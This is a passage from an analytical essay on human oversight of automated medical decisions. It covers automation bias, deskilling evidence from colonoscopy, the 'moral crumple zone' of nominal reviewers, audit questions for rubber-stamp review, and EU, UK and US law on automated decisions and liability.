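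Even with this bias, the tool may have done more good than harm. The reviewers found 118 cases in which its advice had led clinicians to reduce or remove a risk in their original notes, compared with the 67 in which clinicians failed to catch harmful advice. They found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

The study also gives a reason to distrust in-house checks. Korom and colleagues describe an audit in which Penda's own quality team scored 100 outputs of this earlier version and judged none unsafe. At the rate the outside reviewers found, about eight would have been unsafe. The software may have changed between the two checks, but the company's team may also have been more lenient.

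Software designers often try to prevent automation bias by showing how confident the program is or explaining its answer. In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither made a significant difference. A more promising method is to have the clinician record her own decision before she sees the program's. That takes as long as working without the program, so an institution that bought the program to save clinicians' time has little reason to adopt this method.

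### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Automation bias affects decisions made while the software is running, whereas deskilling would show up when it is switched off. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs can now mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. Hospitals judge doctors who perform colonoscopies by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

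Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

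A fall of a fifth among experienced doctors within about three months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study can't establish that it did. It didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so other changes that winter, such as in the workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The size of the fall also varied greatly between centres. After AI was introduced, the detection rate in examinations that used it was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, even though these programs normally raise detection, which suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

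The adenomas missed after the change may also have been less important. The Hospitalist reports that among patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) before the change and 0.28 after it. Multiplying these averages by the detection rates gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. Endoscopists found six cancers before the change and eight after, too few to compare.

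If the effect is real, it may reflect a new habit more than "deskilling". Doctors are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they might well get used to waiting for the program's mark and search less actively without it. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, and researchers could test this by taking the program away for a few months and measuring again.

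The results at Penda suggest the opposite. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which a clinician's first draft set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The clinicians were apparently learning to avoid the mistakes, or at least to write drafts that didn't set off alerts. Penda's clinicians write down their own view before the tool comments on it, whereas the colonoscopy program may mark a growth before the doctor has seen it. Whether software weakens a skill or teaches it could depend on that order, but nobody has yet tested Penda's clinicians with the tool switched off.

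### Noticing what the form leaves out

The accuracy studies leave room for three arguments in favour of human judgement. (The demand that someone must answer for a decision is separate, since it doesn't depend on how well she decides.)

One argument for letting clinicians override the software is that they may notice a decisive fact it lacks. This justifies overrides only if such facts do turn up and clinicians notice them without imagining too many others. For the woman who phoned Kaiser, the suicide attempt just outside the script's five-day window was such a fact.

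Clinicians will have fewer facts to themselves as software takes in more. Designers can point out that a form can include any fact common enough to foresee, and that a language model can read free text. But no form can list every rare event, and software can use only the information it receives. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a sign of a possible heart defect. AI Consult reads only typed notes, so it could not detect the sound itself, but she credits it with helping her catch the defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

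Njeri's case shows the value of a human observer, who need not also make the decision. In the shock-therapy study, the staff's impressions were most useful once they were entered into the equation. A service could therefore keep clinicians to examine patients and leave the decisions to software, provided that the software can use whatever the clinicians notice. Australia's system doesn't meet that condition, because its algorithm doesn't use assessors' notes.

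The argument for a human decision-maker applies to work in which a clinician meets the patient and cases vary widely, such as triage, home-care assessment or deciding whether a frail patient who lives alone can go home. It applies poorly where the person and the software have the same information. An insurer's doctor who reads only the file that the program has already processed will seldom find a decisive fact that the program missed.

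### Keeping the skill to check the software

Software sometimes fails, as Tessa's did after an unannounced update. If only a skilled person can recognise the failure, and skill fades without practice, then an institution that stops letting its clinicians make decisions will eventually lose the ability to tell when the software is wrong. The Polish study provides some evidence that skill fades without practice, though less than the headlines suggested.

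If the software decides better than clinicians do, patients whose cases are left to clinicians to keep them in practice are more likely to get a wrong decision. The number of extra errors may be small, however. Suppose that clinicians are right in 80% of cases and the software in 85%, and that clinicians decide 5% of cases unaided. Out of 1,000 cases, they would decide 50 and make, on average, 2.5 more errors than the software would have. The service could avoid some of those errors by running the software on these cases too and having a second clinician review any disagreement before the decision takes effect. It would also learn how often the clinicians and the software disagree, and a sudden rise would be an early warning of a fault in the software.

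Some fields have other ways to check, such as running new mammogram software on stored images. The argument is stronger where no later test reveals the right answer, as in therapy or home care. It is also stronger where a person must take over at once if the software fails, as in colonoscopy, where a doctor has to hold the instrument anyway.

The risk that clinicians will lose their skills justifies, at most, having them regularly decide a sample of cases without AI. It doesn't justify having a clinician sign every file, since nobody keeps a skill by approving someone else's answers. Under Utah's plan for Doctronic, doctors will eventually check 5–10% of renewals. That share is about right, but to keep their skills the doctors would need to decide those cases themselves instead of reviewing the chatbot's work.

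### Resisting the payer

An insurer that wants to approve less care can change one threshold in its software and affect every later decision. It would have to instruct several hundred clinicians to get the same result, and some would refuse or tell a regulator. Much of what the public knows about Kaiser's triage comes from its therapists. This argument holds regardless of average accuracy, but only if the payer controls the software and gains from refusing care, and the clinician puts the patient first and can do so without losing her job.

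That last condition often fails. UnitedHealth's medical directors and the clinicians in Medicare's WISeR pilot work for companies that gain financially when care is refused, and Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the files. Clinicians outside the insurer also have interests. For example, a surgeon who is paid for each operation has a reason to find operations necessary.

I think the argument survives this objection, but in a narrower form. The patient is protected by the decision-maker's independence from the payer, and a human decision-maker isn't necessarily independent. A reviewer who earns the same fee whether she approves or refuses can resist the payer's pressure more easily than an insurer's employee can. A published formula may also be less subject to the payer's influence, if outsiders have tested it and the payer can't quietly change it. Employees who make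 these decisions need protection from punishment for disagreeing with the software, as California's vetoed AB 2575 would have provided.

The argument matters most in prior authorisation, setting funding levels and deciding when coverage ends, because the payer profits from one answer and nobody can easily prove that answer wrong. It matters less in reading mammograms, where later results usually show whether a programme recalls too few or too many women.

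## Who answers for an automated decision

Even software that decides better than a clinician will sometimes be wrong, and a patient it harms will want someone to answer for the mistake. Answering for it can mean explaining the decision, correcting it, paying for the harm or being punished. One of these may happen without the others. For example, Doctronic's malpractice insurance in Utah may compensate an injured patient, but it doesn't oblige anyone to explain why the chatbot renewed her prescription.

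### One patient, three parties

Suppose a 78-year-old woman called Ruth is in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. A developer's program predicts she will be ready to go home after 14 days. Her insurer bought the program and tells staff to stay close to its predictions. On day 14 a doctor employed by the insurer signs the notice that ends her coverage. Ruth goes home, and three days later she falls and breaks her wrist.

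Ruth's daughter asks for an explanation. The doctor knows what the program predicted but not why. The insurer doesn't know either, because the developer treats the program's weights as a trade secret. The developer knows the weights but has never seen Ruth's file.

Ruth appeals and wins ten more days in the facility, but too late to prevent the fall. The insurer doesn't tell the developer about successful appeals, so nobody corrects the program. If it underestimates recovery times for people who live alone, it will make the same mistake with the next patient who does.

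When Ruth sues for compensation, the developer says that its program only makes predictions and that a doctor made the decision. The doctor says she never treated Ruth and used the tool her employer gave her. The insurer says that it decided only what it would pay for and that Ruth could have stayed at her own expense.

The doctor is the most likely to be punished. A medical board can discipline her for signing without reading the file, but it has no power over the developer or over a manager who allowed her three minutes per case. A regulator could fine the insurer, but would probably need evidence from many cases.

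### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the position Ruth's doctor is in. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters, and the accident began when one of them clogged. A valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper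 headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that the public story singled them out and neglected the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

The comparison only partly fits doctors who sign denials for insurers. The operators couldn't see the water level, whereas a doctor who signs denials in batches could open the files. If her employer would dismiss her for falling behind, much of the blame belongs to the employer, but she still knows she is signing judgements she hasn't made.

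Reviewers may not feel responsible for an automated decision. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than people who had one. An institution that relies on reviewers to feel responsible may therefore weaken that feeling by leaving them nothing to decide.

### Green's case against required oversight

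Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. People often accept wrong results and reject right ones, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

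Even when human reviewers don't catch errors, their presence may persuade officials and the public that flawed software is safe to use. Having reviewers also lets an agency take credit for the software's accuracy and blame its staff for the mistakes. Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

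Green would require agencies to publish evidence that both the software and the human review are effective, and to get public approval before using either. If staff would often have to override a program, he thinks the agency should improve it or not use it.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so his conclusion may be too broad for medicine. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists often overruled the software, and screening still found more cancers. But the trial supports his remedy, because the researchers tested the software and the radiologist's role together. The Australian Ombudsman found that the health department had tested only earlier versions of its home-care tool.

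### A test for nominal review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions under which human review can work. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge it, be in control of her own actions, and intend to reduce the risk.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has collected cases where these conditions were missing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish software that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

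The following test turns these conditions into questions that an auditor could ask about a clinician's review.

| Condition | Question | Sign of nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does she have for each file, and is there a daily limit? | She signs faster than anyone could read |
| Information | Can she see the patient's records and the reasons for the result? | She sees only a score |
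| Authority | Can she change the result before it takes effect? | She can only check the data entry |
| Freedom to disagree | Do her pay, her job or her employer's income depend on her answer? | She has to justify overrides but not approvals |
| Results | Does she catch errors that auditors have planted? | She approves most of them |

Review has to pass the check in every row, because an hour with each file doesn't help a doctor who can't change the result. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes several of these checks, such as workload limits, protection from reprisals and planted errors. In a clinical setting, auditors would have to remove the planted errors before they affected a patient.

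Counting overrides would be simpler than planting errors, but it wouldn't show whether the overrides were correct. Green reports that some European guidance treats decisions as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. Suppose a program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and two doctors each override it 40 times. One corrects 35 errors and creates 5, leaving 980 cases right. The other picks cases at random, so she corrects about 2 errors and creates 38, leaving about 914 right. Both have the same override rate, but the first doctor would catch more planted errors.

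The employer's interests affect a reviewer's decisions even when the reviewer has time and authority. The EDPS cites a study in which the European Commission's research centre examined hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

### European law and the clinician who always agrees

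The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, restricts automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A decision that relies on health data needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

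The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign. A woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the factors in her score, and said its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

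Ruth's daughter faced the same problem. If Ruth lived in the EU and her doctor always accepted the program's prediction, a court could well treat the prediction as the decision. Ruth could then ask whoever produced the prediction for meaningful information about the logic behind it. But the judgment concerned lending, where a low score almost always led to a refusal, and a court might find that a doctor relied on a prediction less heavily. If a hospital ran its own software, the main question would be whether the doctor genuinely reviewed the prediction. Article 22 might still allow the arrangement, since a national law could authorise it with safeguards.

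The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The developer isn't in breach if a clinician always accepts the system's score, provided she had the means to disagree. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on developers neglects the working conditions that cause the bias, and that the duty to keep overseers aware of it will be hard to enforce.

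These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU adopted changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

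Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, British law has generally allowed automated decisions with safeguards, instead of banning them with exceptions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Strict limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, according to the law firm Wiggin. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it should still count as automated if a clinician approves every score unread. But the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has found that organisations provide meaningful involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

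The European Commission has also proposed making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

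### Malpractice and product liability

Data protection law mostly helps patients get an explanation or a correction. For compensation, they usually depend on malpractice or product liability law.

A patient suing for malpractice must show that a clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague and injured her as a result. Following software is not negligent in itself, but it is not a complete defence either. In a product liability case, the patient sues the maker over a defective product and often doesn't have to prove carelessness. But when the patient receives the product through a doctor, an American manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor. Having a clinician sign off may therefore protect the developer from some claims, even if she never changes a result.

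The payer can be harder to hold liable than either. A federal law on employee benefits covers most Americans insured through a private employer and limits what they can recover. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), one patient said she had suffered complications after her insurer's nurse refused to cover a longer hospital stay. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred her claim for damages under state law. Such a patient can generally sue for the benefit itself. If an insurer wrongly refuses $5,000 of care and the patient suffers a $60,000 injury, the insurer may owe only the $5,000 plus legal costs. In the earlier cost model, the insurer's share of the harm, s, would be close to zero.

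Liability can also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had spotted it. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow the software even when she doubts it. The study was about missed diagnoses, so it doesn't show how jurors would judge a doctor who overrode an insurer's program to approve care.

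Recent reforms put more responsibility on companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, which would matter in a case like Tessa's. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. But in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people sue over careless use of AI, so the reforms do less for a patient harmed by the way a hospital used software that had no defect.

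Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were careless or that the software caused the injury. In Florida, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that parts of her product liability case could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective.

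Compensation does not have to depend on finding someone to blame. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment through a public scheme and largely bars them from suing for damages. A similar fund for automated decisions would have paid Ruth without a dispute over who made the decision. But it would leave developers and payers with little financial reason to prevent harm unless it charged them according to the harm they caused.

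### Is a patient owed a human decision?

Some people think a patient has a right to a human decision even if software is more accurate. One argument for this right is based on individual justice, the idea that a decision should respond to a person's own circumstances and not only to statistics about similar people. Green, citing the philosopher Reuben Binns, accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

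The argument assumes that a human will consider the person's circumstances, which a doctor who only nominally reviews a decision does not do. It also assumes that being heard by a human is worth some loss of accuracy. With the accuracy rates invented earlier, 85% for software and 80% for clinicians, having humans decide 1,000 patients' cases would produce 50 more errors than using software. Patients who care mainly about getting well could reasonably object to accepting those additional errors for the sake of a right to a human decision that they never wanted.

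Evidence on what patients want is mixed. In a Pew Research Center survey in December 2022, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their health provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations. But when Robertson and colleagues (2023) asked American patients to choose between a doctor and an AI-based clinic in an imaginary case, only 53% chose the doctor. More patients chose the AI when told it had proved more accurate. Both studies concern hypothetical choices and predate today's software, and neither covers an insurer refusing to pay.

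These answers support a patient's right to choose a clinician more strongly than a rule that a human must always decide. If half of the 1,000 patients chose a clinician, there would be 25 extra errors instead of 50, and they would affect only people who had accepted the risk. When clinicians are scarce, though, each patient who chooses one also takes an appointment from someone else.

The case for a human is stronger when the right answer depends on what the patient values. Records of past patients can't show whether Ruth would rather risk a fall at home or spend another week in a facility. Software could ask her, so this doesn't prove that a human must decide, but someone or something has to listen to her and be able to act on the answer. A right to appeal to a person afterwards is a weak substitute because, as Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to use it, and the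 harm may already have happened. Ruth needed someone with the power to extend her coverage to ask about the stairs at home before it ended.
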